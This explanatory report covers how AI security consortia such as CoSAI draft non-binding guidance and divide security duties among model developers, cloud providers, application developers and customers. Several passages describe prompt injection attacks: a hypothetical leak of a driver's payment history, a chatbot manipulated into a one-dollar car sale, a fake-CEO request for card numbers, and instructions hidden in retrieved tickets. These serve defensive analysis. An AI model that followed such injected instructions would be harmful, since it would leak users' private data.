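# How industry consortia write AI security standards and divide responsibility between cloud providers and model developers

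## The companies involved, and the cloud security model they started from

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence now write much of the guidance on how to secure it. They do this through consortia, in which firms that often compete draft documents that are not binding by themselves. A good part of this work concerns who should secure what, because a single AI product usually has several companies behind it, and each can secure only some parts of it. Companies had already faced a simpler version of this problem in cloud computing, where they published a division of responsibility between the provider and the customer. The AI frameworks extend that division.

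The support assistant at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, relies on a typical arrangement between companies. According to Lyft (2025), when a driver writes that earnings are missing, the assistant already has the driver's last three rides and payment history and can act to fix the problem. Anthropic trained Claude, the model the assistant uses. Lyft reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that lets customers send requests to a model without running any machines themselves.

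Anthropic is the model developer here, which some frameworks call the "model provider". It trains a model and sells access to it. AWS is the cloud provider, which rents out the computers and the platform. Lyft is both the application developer, because it built a product on top of the model, and the customer, because it buys the AI service and decides what data goes in. Even in this simple case the roles overlap a little, since an AWS team, the Generative AI Innovation Center, helped Lyft build the assistant.

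Suppose, for illustration, that someone typed a message that made the assistant reveal another driver's payment history. This is called prompt injection, in which text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Anthropic could have trained the model to resist better, AWS could have offered a filter that caught the message, and Lyft could have kept the assistant from accessing other drivers' records. Each company could fairly blame the other two. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), one of the consortia, calls the result the "finger-pointing cycle".

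### The line between provider and customer

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is the classic statement of how a cloud provider and its customers divide responsibility for security. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one physical machine. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there.

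How the provider and customer divide security work depends on what the customer rents. A company with its own data centre owns the whole stack and must secure all of it, according to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*. If the company rents raw machines (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), the provider secures the physical layer and the customer secures nearly everything above it. On Amazon's EC2 machines, for example, the customer must patch the operating system, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. With a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS), the provider also takes over the operating system, while the customer remains responsible for its applications and data, as Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains. The customer has the least to do when it rents a finished application such as Microsoft 365 (software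 as a service, or SaaS).

Under this model, the customer always has some responsibility. AWS runs its storage service S3 up to the point where customers connect to it, but the customer must still classify its data, choose the encryption options and decide who can read what. If a customer mistakenly opens a storage folder to the whole internet, the customer is responsible, even if AWS has secured the building where the data is stored.

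Responsibility is divided by control, meaning a specific safeguard that someone can put in place and check. The customer inherits some controls from AWS, such as the physical protection of the data centre, and has to supply others entirely by itself. AWS calls a third group "shared", which is a little misleading because each piece of work still has only one owner. In patching, for example, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure, while the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. The cloud model works in practice because both sides can tell who is responsible for almost any component.

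### Microsoft's three layers for AI

Microsoft adapted the cloud security model to AI by dividing an AI application into three layers. The bottom layer, the AI platform, contains the systems that run the AI model, the training data, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why later disputes are so often about them. Security work at this layer includes filtering harmful instructions from the model's input and harmful content from its output.

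The AI application layer is the product that people see. It may be a thin interface that passes a question to the model and returns the reply, or it may add company documents, stored memory and plug-ins that connect to other systems. Whoever builds it needs a second safety system to inspect what the application sends to the model and what passes through each plug-in and data connection.

The AI usage layer covers who may log in, from which device, what data they may use and which rules apply. Microsoft puts more weight on user behaviour here than it would for ordinary software, because users of generative AI have so much influence over the output.

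In Lyft's case, Claude and Bedrock are both part of the platform layer. The application layer consists of the assistant and its connections to ride and payment records, and the usage layer includes riders, drivers, and Lyft's rules for the service.

Microsoft generally assigns each security duty to whoever performs the task, which depends on which of the three cloud service models the customer uses. A company that runs its own model on rented machines secures the model, the data and the application, according to Microsoft's e-book on AI security. On a managed platform, Microsoft secures the underlying services and shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration. In every case, the customer remains responsible for governing use through policies, reviews, staff training and access controls.

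| Way of renting | Ordinary cloud example | AI example | What the customer still secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS (raw machines) | Amazon EC2 | A company's own model on rented machines | Operating system, model, application, data, users |
| PaaS (managed platform) | A hosted environment for building software | Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI | Application, data, users, and a share of how the model is tuned and connected |
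| SaaS (finished application) | Microsoft 365 | Microsoft Copilot | Data, users, settings |

Microsoft advises companies to start with the bottom row because it requires the least expertise. This advice follows from the model and also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

According to CoSAI, AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model by May 2026. It does offer the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts AI systems into four scopes by how much they can do without a human. The matrix helps customers see how risky their projects are, but it does not sort them by company.

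### Where the old line stops fitting

The cloud model has two parties, but Lyft's assistant has three companies behind it. The extra company is not necessarily a problem, since customers have always run other firms' software on rented machines, and under the old model they patched whatever they installed. That rule fails for a model like Claude because Lyft cannot patch Claude and, on Bedrock, does not even hold a copy. Microsoft's three layers do not fully solve this, since they divide the work between the customer and "an AI provider", as though the firm that runs the platform had also made the model. That is sometimes true, but Microsoft's own AI platform gives access to more than 11,000 models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). CoSAI adds specialised AI platforms and suppliers of agent software to the list of firms that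 a buyer may have to deal with, each under its own contract, and warns that there may be nobody in such a chain who can see all of it.

A model's behaviour is also probabilistic. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* contrasts this with traditional software, which carries out fixed instructions. An auditor can check whether an operating system has the latest patch. But a language model draws its output from a range of likely continuations, so the same attack can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and no patch fixes the vulnerability permanently. Users can also get a model to do things its designers never intended. One of CoSAI's examples is a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The servers were working properly, and it is hard to say who would be responsible for the failure under the older cloud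 security model.

Training data is harder to fit into the cloud model, which makes customers responsible for data because they put it there, whereas a model's training data was there before the customer arrived. Lyft can classify its own payment records, but it can't inspect everything that Claude learned from, and it would be among the last to find out if some of that material was poisoned or unlawfully obtained. CoSAI would have developers publish model cards, which describe a model's origins, test results and intended uses. In a table comparing its framework with the older three-layer models, CoSAI marks the governance of training data as "not addressed" by the older models. This is slightly unfair to Microsoft, whose platform layer includes safeguarding training data but doesn't assign responsibility for checking where the data came from.

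Agents are models that take actions through software tools with some independence from the user. With ordinary generative AI, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, but AWS describes an agent as planning and carrying out a series of steps by itself, at machine speed and with real-world consequences. Lyft's assistant is a relatively simple case because the records it consults belong to Lyft. In a single task, another agent could fetch a document from one company's service, pass it to a tool run by a second company and write the result into a third company's database. CoSAI points out that accountability for the information does not automatically pass from one company to the next along with the information itself.

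In these frameworks, the accountable party answers for an outcome and the responsible party does the work, and the two can be different companies. For identity and access management, CoSAI makes the organisation that deploys the AI accountable and the cloud provider responsible, so Lyft would answer for who gets access while AWS would run the system that checks them. For content filtering, CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for work that the deploying organisation does. Everyday English treats the two words as synonyms, and CoSAI does too when it describes an "accountability framework" that settles "who is responsible". An accountable company can have to pay for a mistake regardless of who did the work, as when a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

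### The bodies that write the guidance

Five organisations wrote most of the documents discussed here. Google announced one of the youngest, the Coalition for Secure AI, in July 2024, with founding sponsors including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the payments company PayPal. The coalition is an open project under OASIS, an established standards organisation, and aims to produce shared guidance and tools for securing AI systems. These include its May 2026 responsibility framework, which is meant to give every component exactly one accountable party.

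The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

The other three are older than the current wave of AI. Security practitioners started the Cloud Security Alliance in 2008 to write guidance on good practice for cloud computing, and it has since extended its lists of controls to AI. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up the Open Source Security Foundation in 2020 with backing from companies such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and JPMorgan Chase. It works on the security of open-source software, which nearly every AI system depends on. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, dates from 2001 and is more a community of volunteers than a group of companies. It is best known for its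 top-ten lists of security risks, and Microsoft refers customers to the list for applications built on language models.

Nobody has to follow what these bodies publish. Formal standards differ in that a recognised standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), approves them under set rules, and laws and contracts can then refer to them.

### One company, several roles

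Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three large American cloud providers, all belong to both CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Each also trains its own models. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and Microsoft introduced its first in-house models, the MAI series, in 2025. The three companies also own large stakes in the independent developers whose models they host.

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, according to prospectus figures cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all. Microsoft, Google and five chip companies were among the buyers of a further $26 billion of stock that Anthropic sold privately at the same time (Anthropic, 2026).

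The OpenAI figures are less recent. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $50 billion commitment from Amazon in February 2026. By the end of July, Amazon had paid in full and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft held about 27% at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a Microsoft filing. OpenAI's February round raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, that round alone would reduce a 27% holding to between 23 and 24%, so its stake is probably lower now.

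In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) argues that such stakes are hedges, because a cloud company whose own models fall behind still profits from whoever overtook them. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and their leverage comes more from contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, Lichtenberg reports, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest in its prospectus as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

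Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out machines and train models, which gives them some reason to divide duties fairly between cloud providers and developers when they work in a consortium. A firm that did only one of these would prefer to make the other side responsible for flaws in a model. The same incentive doesn't apply to dividing duties between suppliers and customers, because all three are mainly suppliers, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. Some customers have helped found consortia too, including PayPal at CoSAI and JPMorgan Chase at the Open Source Security Foundation.

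## How a proposal becomes published guidance

CoSAI's responsibility framework began as a short public proposal on GitHub. *Shared Responsibility Model for AI* proposed dividing accountability between customers, service providers and model developers, and estimated that this would "take a week or two to document". CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026.

The work took about a year, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), which came out two days after the approval. Writing had probably started by 29 September 2025, the access date for one of the cited web pages. Holding the proposers to their estimate is slightly unfair, because two weeks of writing can easily take months when people do it alongside their jobs. The document also grew. The proposal had three groups of companies, while the published 35-page framework has five layers, eight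 roles, a scale of agent autonomy, a twelve-month plan for putting it into practice and lists of the evidence that suppliers should provide.

The proposers named "scope creep" as a drawback, meaning that the guidance could cover too many types of vendor or too many regulated industries. They also expected disputes over who owned what, and thought that legal, sales, security and research staff might see the subject differently. Even so, they asked for help from a wide range of people, including customers, government relations staff and specialists in healthcare and finance. Seeking such broad input was sensible, but it is unlikely to have kept the document short.

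CoSAI considered two alternatives to writing a new framework. It could have adopted Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model, but that left out industry and regional rules and was written before agents became common. It could also have worked with the Cloud Security Alliance, which had published its own proposal in July 2023. CoSAI instead wrote a separate framework that cites both as models it extends. *CoSAI Wizards*, a tool on lead author Bill Stout's GitHub site, uses the framework's five layers to explain draft 0.7, so the layers were in place before the final version.

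### Who pays and who votes

OASIS supplies the rules, staff support and legal agreements for its Open Projects, including CoSAI. Sponsors pay for the work and vote on the results, and anyone may contribute for free.

Sponsors start such a project by submitting a charter that defines its scope. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2021), the project's board may later narrow or clarify that scope but may not widen it. OASIS Open (2022) has since revised the rules, so some details may have changed. CoSAI's charter (2024) covered model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, but excluded misinformation, hallucinations, bias and other content safety issues.

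This boundary is hard to keep to. CoSAI's framework uses the example of an airline chatbot that made a mistake about bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and its mistake was closer to a hallucination than to a security failure. The example breaks no rule, because the scope formally limits only documents that are on their way to becoming standards, but it suggests that customers' worries about responsibility go beyond the subject CoSAI chose.

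Sponsors' annual dues mostly depend on their size, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*.

| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Premier sponsor, any size | $70,000 |
| General sponsor, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| 500 to 1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| 100 to 499 employees | $12,500 |
| 10 to 99 employees | $6,300 |
| Fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Academic bodies, nonprofit trade associations and some government agencies | $1,300 |

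Every sponsor is entitled to one vote on the governing board, whatever it pays, so a start-up with eight employees has the same vote as Google. The board sets the strategy and budget, approves official publications and decides which work to put forward as a standard. Premier sponsors get more publicity and, according to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, may direct up to $20,000 of their dues to an extra service if the board agrees.

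A seat on the technical steering committee, which oversees the drafting, is a more useful privilege. In its governance document, CoSAI (2024) offers a seat to each premier sponsor and each founding sponsor. The board then appoints a few people from outside the sponsors, at most one for each active workstream. A general sponsor that joined after the founding therefore has a vote on the board but no automatic seat on the committee.

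The large AI companies all qualify. OASIS Open lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as founding premier sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI among the founding general sponsors. Meta later joined as a premier sponsor, when CoSAI had more than 40 partner organisations, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*. To stop any of them from doubling its influence, CoSAI bars companies from holding two votes on the committee and requires the committee to choose its own board representative from outside the sponsors.

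Workstreams write the guidance. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* describes four, covering the software supply chain, the work of security defenders, risk governance and the design of agent systems. Their leads need not work for a sponsor. The division between workstreams is loose. For example, the responsibility framework came out of workstream 2, on defenders, although CoSAI's list puts the group on shared responsibility under workstream 3, on governance.

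Contributors must sign a contributor licence agreement before adding text. The agreement lets CoSAI publish the text under an open licence and includes a patent promise that takes effect only if the text ends up in a specification. Anyone contributing on behalf of an employer also needs the employer's signature. CoSAI says it needs these signatures so that its work can later advance to OASIS standards and perhaps to ISO.

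Workstreams usually meet every week or two, and their mailing lists are public. According to CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members*, participants also keep drafts in a Google Drive that only workstream members can open. Anybody can join a workstream, but an outsider who checks only GitHub may miss part of the process.

While a draft is in progress, the workstreams use "lazy consensus", where a change goes through unless someone objects. Final approval is stricter and begins with the workstream's leads securing agreement among their contributors. The steering committee and the board then get five days to review the document, the committee votes, and the board holds a three-to-five-day call for consensus. The 2021 OASIS rules also require fourteen days' notice to contributors before the board decides on a formal release. These steps can be completed in about a month if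 nobody objects, so most of the year it took to produce the framework was probably spent writing it and reaching agreement inside the workstream.

### Whose names are on the framework

The framework's credits list nine contributors. Three gave work addresses at large companies (Cisco, Intel and Meta), and the other six gave personal addresses or addresses at lesser-known domains. Those six include the three lead authors, Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson, who also edited the document. The people with addresses at Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell reviewed the framework but are not listed as contributors.

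This is some evidence that the biggest suppliers didn't simply write the rules to suit themselves, but it is fairly weak because readers can learn little about someone's employer from a personal email address. Josiah Hagen, who co-leads workstream 2, appears in the credits with a Gmail address, while CoSAI's GitHub page lists Hagen under the security company Trend Micro. In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI thanks the software company ServiceNow for contributing, yet no ServiceNow address appears in the credits. Perhaps a ServiceNow employee signed up with a personal address.

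Reviewers can also change a text through their comments. Two of the nine reviewers help lead the bodies that approved the framework. David LaBianca of Google co-chairs the governing board and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic co-chairs the steering committee, according to CoSAI's main GitHub page. Authors would presumably take their comments seriously. Three other reviewers were also contributors, so they were partly checking their own work.

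Google also contributed to the document indirectly. In September 2025 it gave CoSAI data from its Secure AI Framework, including a map of AI security risks, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The responsibility framework takes its eight roles, such as "model provider" and "AI platform provider", from CoSAI's version of that map. CoSAI's members may have revised the roles after the donation, but a company that supplies the categories has some influence over who gets which duty, even if none of its staff drafts the text.

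Nobody with a Microsoft or OpenAI address appears in the credits, although both companies were founding sponsors and could have voted through their board representatives. A reviewer's name in the credits doesn't commit the reviewer's employer to anything. CoSAI attached a disclaimer that the views in the framework do not necessarily represent those of all its members, "including reviewers and their organizations", so a customer negotiating with Amazon can't cite the framework as proof that Amazon has already agreed to it.

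The credits list only who took part, so the workstream's mailing list and the steering committee's minutes are better sources for which company argued for which change. The credits may also omit help from AI systems. CoSAI lets contributors draft with these systems if people review and edit the output, and it aims to document any substantial use. It also suggests that editors vary the systems they use, to avoid complaints from vendors about fairness.

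### What "Non-Standards Track" means

CoSAI published the framework as a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", a type of document that OASIS Open describes as "informative and explanatory in nature". Under the *OASIS TC Handbook*, these documents cannot contain normative language, meaning instructions that someone must follow to claim conformance. OASIS wrote these definitions for its technical committees, which are separate from Open Projects like CoSAI, but the label seems to mean much the same for both.

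CoSAI sometimes words the framework's guidance as requirements. For instance, it writes that organisations "must collect evidence" that approval steps or guardrails work for certain agents. But CoSAI also says that the compliance controls it mentions are illustrations, and a "must" becomes binding only if a customer copies it into a contract or a regulator adopts it.

The label also affects patent rights. When an Open Project approves a specification, each contributor promises not to sue people over patents they can't avoid infringing when they implement that contributor's work. Members of the governing board make a similar promise for the whole specification. This stops a company from helping to write a specification and then demanding fees from everyone who uses it. These promises don't cover the responsibility framework, but following it is unlikely to infringe a patent because it divides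 duties, such as AWS running the login system and Lyft deciding who may log in. Such a promise would matter a great deal for a technical format that many companies had to build into their products.

A document on the standards track must go through more steps. Under the 2021 rules, the board must give notice and then approve it as a project specification by a "special majority", which is higher than an ordinary majority. The board then needs three statements from organisations that have used the specification before it can nominate the document as a candidate OASIS Standard. The candidate goes through public review and a further round of consent, after which OASIS can submit it to outside bodies such as ISO.

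The closest CoSAI has come to this so far seems to be the Open Delegation & Identity Standard (ODIS). It is meant to let a computer system establish which person or company an agent represents and what authority that agent has. Despite the name, it was still a draft when CoSAI (2026) reported on a working session held in late August. The session included two live demonstrations, and CoSAI asked participants to build their own implementations and report back. ODIS is a natural candidate because it can work only if software from different companies follows the same format, whereas a division of responsibility can be useful even if every company adapts it slightly.

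Most of CoSAI's output is guidance. The list below combines CoSAI's (2026) review of its second year with the later announcements on its website.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Signing ML Artifacts* | Detecting tampering with models |
| October 2025 | *AI Incident Response Framework* | Handling attacks and failures |
| January 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* | Connections between models and tools |
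| March 2026 | *The Future of Agentic Security* | Groups of agents inside companies |
| April 2026 | *Agentic Identity and Access Management* | What agents may access |
| May 2026 | *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Who answers for each part of an AI system |
| September 2026 | *Zero Trust for AI Systems* | Treating the AI system as a possible insider threat |
| September 2026 | *MCP Security*, version 2.0 | A revision that companies can audit against |
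| October 2026 | *Artifact Integrity Maturity Model* | How much proof a model's supply chain needs |

The two MCP papers show why a consortium might prefer to stay off the standards track. CoSAI published the first in January, presented it at a security conference, collected the questions people kept asking and released a second version by September. That would be hard with a document that needed a special majority, three statements of use and a public review. But a company that writes a CoSAI paper into a contract has to name the version, or its obligations may be out of date within months.

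### The Cloud Security Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum

The Cloud Security Alliance has a looser process than CoSAI. Its working groups are open to volunteers whether or not their employers are members, and they commonly ask the public to comment on drafts. People can also propose ideas on its blog, which is much quicker because a post does not have to satisfy 40 organisations, though posts carry less weight for the same reason. The 2023 proposal that CoSAI considered joining was a blog post by Vishwas Manral, published almost three years before CoSAI approved its own framework. In January 2026 the alliance also published a six-level scale of agent autonomy on its blog, and CoSAI cited it four months later.

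The alliance also earns money from the people who use its guidance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* advertises a year of corporate membership and support for $15,000, including credits for benefits such as training and designations like "Trusted Cloud Provider" that a company can show customers. This gives the alliance a commercial reason to write guidance that it can teach and assess. That may help customers, because a list of controls that somebody checks is more useful to them than a paper that companies merely agree with. But it could also encourage the alliance to favour whatever is easy to certify.

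In 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy the most capable models and show a strong commitment to making them safe. A bank or hospital that only buys AI cannot join, and neither can an independent researcher. The Forum has no equivalent of CoSAI's open mailing lists.

A small group like this can be frank. A developer that has found a way to break its own model has good reason to warn other developers, whose models may share the weakness, without revealing the details to attackers. The Forum's members have signed an agreement to share threat information for roughly this purpose. A small group should also reach agreement faster, at least when its members want the same thing. CoSAI sometimes needs privacy too, and held the ODIS working session under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not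 reveal who said it.

A closed group of suppliers is a poor choice for dividing duties between suppliers and customers. Its members have an incentive to leave the awkward work to customers, and they may not know what a hospital's security team can do. CoSAI has a better claim to speak for both sides, since anyone can comment on its drafts and even the largest bank can buy a vote for $31,500 a year. But a company with nobody to send to the meetings benefits less from the right to take part. Of the founding sponsors that OASIS names, only PayPal is obviously a buyer of AI and not a seller of technology.

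These bodies are becoming less separate. CoSAI's charter commits it to working with the Cloud Security Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum where possible, to avoid duplicating their work. By July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance had joined CoSAI's steering committee, along with OWASP and the AI Alliance, another industry group. The Cloud Security Alliance joined about two months too late to influence the responsibility framework from the inside, but it will have a say in the committee's plans if CoSAI writes a second version.

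## Assigning each duty to one party: the framework of the Coalition for Secure AI

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is based on the rule that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. If two companies are accountable for the same activity, each can leave the work to the other and then blame the other when it isn't done. To apply the rule, CoSAI divides an AI system into layers and components and names the kind of company accountable for each component.

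The rule's wording varies between one party "per activity" and one party "per component". This difference causes several of the framework's problems, because a single component, such as a chatbot's connection to a customer database, can involve a dozen activities at several companies.

### Five layers, eight roles and four operating models

Layer 1, business and usage, covers a company's decisions about how to use AI, including its own policies and the rules of its industry. Layer 2, information, covers data, including which records are sensitive, what an agent may look up or remember, and whether employees are pasting company secrets into outside AI tools. Layer 3, the application, includes its plug-ins, safety checks and connections to other systems. Layer 4, the platform, includes the service that runs the model and the computers underneath it. Layer 5, the model provider, covers how the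 developer trained and tested the model, where the training data came from and how the developer discloses flaws.

Compared with Microsoft's three layers, CoSAI's framework mainly adds separate layers for information and for the model's supply chain. The boundary between the first two layers is unclear. CoSAI puts user training and usage policies under information, although they seem to belong under business and usage.

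Requirements start at the top layer and pass down to the lower ones. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) gives the example of a hospital that must show, when audited, who validated a diagnostic tool and what process they followed when the underlying model changed. In layer 1, the hospital must give this evidence to its regulator, but it can't do so without information from the model developer in layer 5.

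The eight roles are model provider, AI platform provider, model-serving provider, agent platform provider, application developer, data provider, AI system governance and AI system user. One company can hold several of them. In Lyft's case, AWS would be both the AI platform provider and the model-serving provider, because Bedrock supplies the computers and runs Claude on them. Lyft would be the application developer, and its risk and compliance staff would handle governance. The drivers who ask for help would be the users.

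However, the tables that assign the duties have only five columns. They leave out data providers and model-serving providers, and they put users in the same column as the organisation that deploys the AI, so a Lyft driver shares a column with Lyft. A reader can usually guess which of them CoSAI means, but the column is too ambiguous to be a good basis for a contract.

CoSAI also adapts the three cloud service models into four operating models. The first three, AI-SaaS, AI-PaaS and IaaS, correspond to the finished applications, managed platforms and raw machines of ordinary cloud computing. The fourth, Agent-PaaS, adds software, such as CrewAI Enterprise, for building and coordinating agents. One product may combine several models, so a company may have to classify each component separately.

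### Who answers for what

For each duty, CoSAI marks each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. Its main tables for layers 2 to 4 assign twelve duties. The table below shows nine of them and omits the column for agent platforms, which have a supporting role in all twelve.

| Duty | Model developer | Cloud provider | Application developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
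| Usage policy (layer 2) | Not involved | Supports | Responsible | Accountable |
| Identity and access management (layer 2) | Not involved | Responsible | Supports | Accountable |
| Content filtering (layer 2) | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Responsible |
| Application design (layer 3) | Not involved | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Plug-ins and data connections (layer 3) | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
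| Application safety systems (layer 3) | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Model safety and security (layer 4) | Accountable | Supports | Supports | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning (layer 4) | Accountable | Supports | Responsible | Supports |
| Computing infrastructure (layer 4) | Supports | Accountable | Supports | Not involved |

Each of the twelve duties in these tables has exactly one accountable party, as the rule requires. The model developer and the application developer are accountable for four each, the customer for three and the cloud provider for one. Counting duties is a crude measure, since running the computing infrastructure is a very large job, but the cloud provider is still accountable for very little considering that it supports nearly everything. Layer 5 has no table of this kind, but the model developer is accountable for all of it.

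The fine-tuning row, which covers training an existing model further on new data, is the hardest to defend. AWS's *Securing generative AI* warns that a model fine-tuned on personal data will contain that data, and that users might retrieve records they have no right to see. The application developer may have chosen the data and done the training, yet CoSAI's table makes the model developer responsible for the result. CoSAI's definition of a model provider partly solves this by including a company that significantly modifies a model "for distribution", but it wouldn't cover a company that fine-tuned a model only for its own chatbot.

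### A chatbot that reveals personal data

CoSAI's main worked example is a prompt injection attack on a company's customer service chatbot. The attack gets past the chatbot's guardrails, the checks meant to block harmful requests and replies, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. The chatbot could be Lyft's assistant, as in the earlier hypothetical where someone obtains another driver's payment history.

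The attack begins when the model follows the attacker's message instead of its operator's instructions. CoSAI holds the model developer responsible for the base model's vulnerability to such messages, and expects the model card to disclose any weaknesses the developer knows about. Anthropic would therefore be responsible for Claude's vulnerability to the message, and for warning Lyft beforehand if it knew about the weakness.

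The assistant then requests the other driver's record and receives it. The application developer is responsible for this step, because its input checks should have caught the message, and its access controls should have kept the assistant from reading the record even if the message got through. The customer is responsible for classifying payment histories as sensitive and for defining what the assistant could read. Lyft is both the developer and the customer, but if a company hired a contractor to build its chatbot, responsibility would depend largely on whether the company had told the contractor that some records were off limits.

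The cloud provider is responsible for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping each customer's processes separate so that an attack on one can't spread to the others. In this example, the chatbot took the data through a connection it was allowed to use, so the leak would still happen even if AWS fully met that responsibility.

According to CoSAI, this division replaces "whose fault is this?" with the questions of which layer's controls failed and who must fix each one. That would help the engineers, who could all start work before anyone settled who was at fault. But it leaves no one responsible for the leak as a whole, because each of the four parties answers only for its part. The example also doesn't settle who should detect and contain the attack. Those questions appear later in the framework, as a sample prompt for readers to give a language model.

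The access controls probably matter most. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* explains that a foundation model (a general-purpose model like Claude) has no built-in access control over the data it receives. If another driver's record reaches the model, the model may repeat it to the user. The application therefore has to check the user's permissions before it sends the model any data.

AWS describes a similar attack in its AI Security Framework, a separate guide to choosing controls. The attacker claims to be the CEO and asks for all the credit card numbers. AWS lists ten successive defences, including a login check and filters on the incoming message and the reply. Another is a policy outside the model that blocks the database query because the agent is allowed to read only the product catalogue. This works even if the attacker has fooled the model completely. All ten defences use AWS products,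 so the example is also a list of products to buy, and AWS doesn't say which company is accountable for each defence.

### The answer depends on the prompt and the platform

Along with the user's message, an application usually sends the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and may add documents it has retrieved for the question. Agent software sends further prompts for planning and for calling tools. CoSAI assigns an accountable party to each kind of text, and that party often changes with the service model.

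| What the model receives | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Planning and tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in guardrails | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |

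Suppose the chatbot leaked the record partly because its system prompt lacked an instruction not to share one driver's data with another. The company would be responsible for the omission if it had built the chatbot on rented machines or on Bedrock, but if it had bought a finished chatbot, the vendor would be responsible, since the vendor wrote the prompt and the company may never have seen it.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, such as a support ticket, and wait for the chatbot to retrieve it. Under IaaS the customer is responsible for the ticket, and under SaaS the application developer is. Under PaaS, CoSAI lists the responsibility as "Shared" but doesn't say between whom. This gap is unfortunate because a chatbot built on Bedrock that retrieves company documents is one of the most obvious uses of a managed platform.

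The customer is responsible for the user's message under all three service models. This is fair when an employee pastes a confidential file into a chatbot, but less fair when a stranger types an attack into software the customer bought ready-made. CoSAI describes the table as identifying who is responsible for the "state" of each input, so the duty to check the message presumably stays with the application developer, as in the chatbot example, though a customer would be wise to have the contract say so.

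The framework also makes the model developer responsible for built-in guardrails in every type of deployment. This makes sense on Bedrock, where customers can't alter Claude. Under IaaS, however, a customer can download an open model, modify it and run it where the developer can't see it. It would be fairer to hold the developer responsible for the guardrails it shipped and the customer responsible for any changes it made.

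People also disagree about which column applies to a service. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala's unofficial guide for companies that use Claude, classifies Claude on Bedrock as IaaS, while CoSAI lists Bedrock under AI-PaaS. The customer would be accountable for an agent's planning prompts under Chuvala's label, but the agent platform would be accountable under CoSAI's. A contract that names the specific service and prompts would avoid this disagreement.

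### How accountability moves as agents gain autonomy

CoSAI sorts agents into six autonomy levels, adapted from SAE J3016, a standard that classifies self-driving cars. The organisation deploying an agent must classify it. At higher levels, humans do less and suppliers are responsible for more.

| Autonomy level | What the human does | Example | Who mainly answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
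| 0, no automation | Carries out every action | Search | User or customer |
| 1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | User or customer |
| 2, human-approved | Approves plans in advance | Document drafting | Application developer |
| 3, human-supervised | Watches the agent work | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4, human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform |
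| 5, full autonomy | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform |

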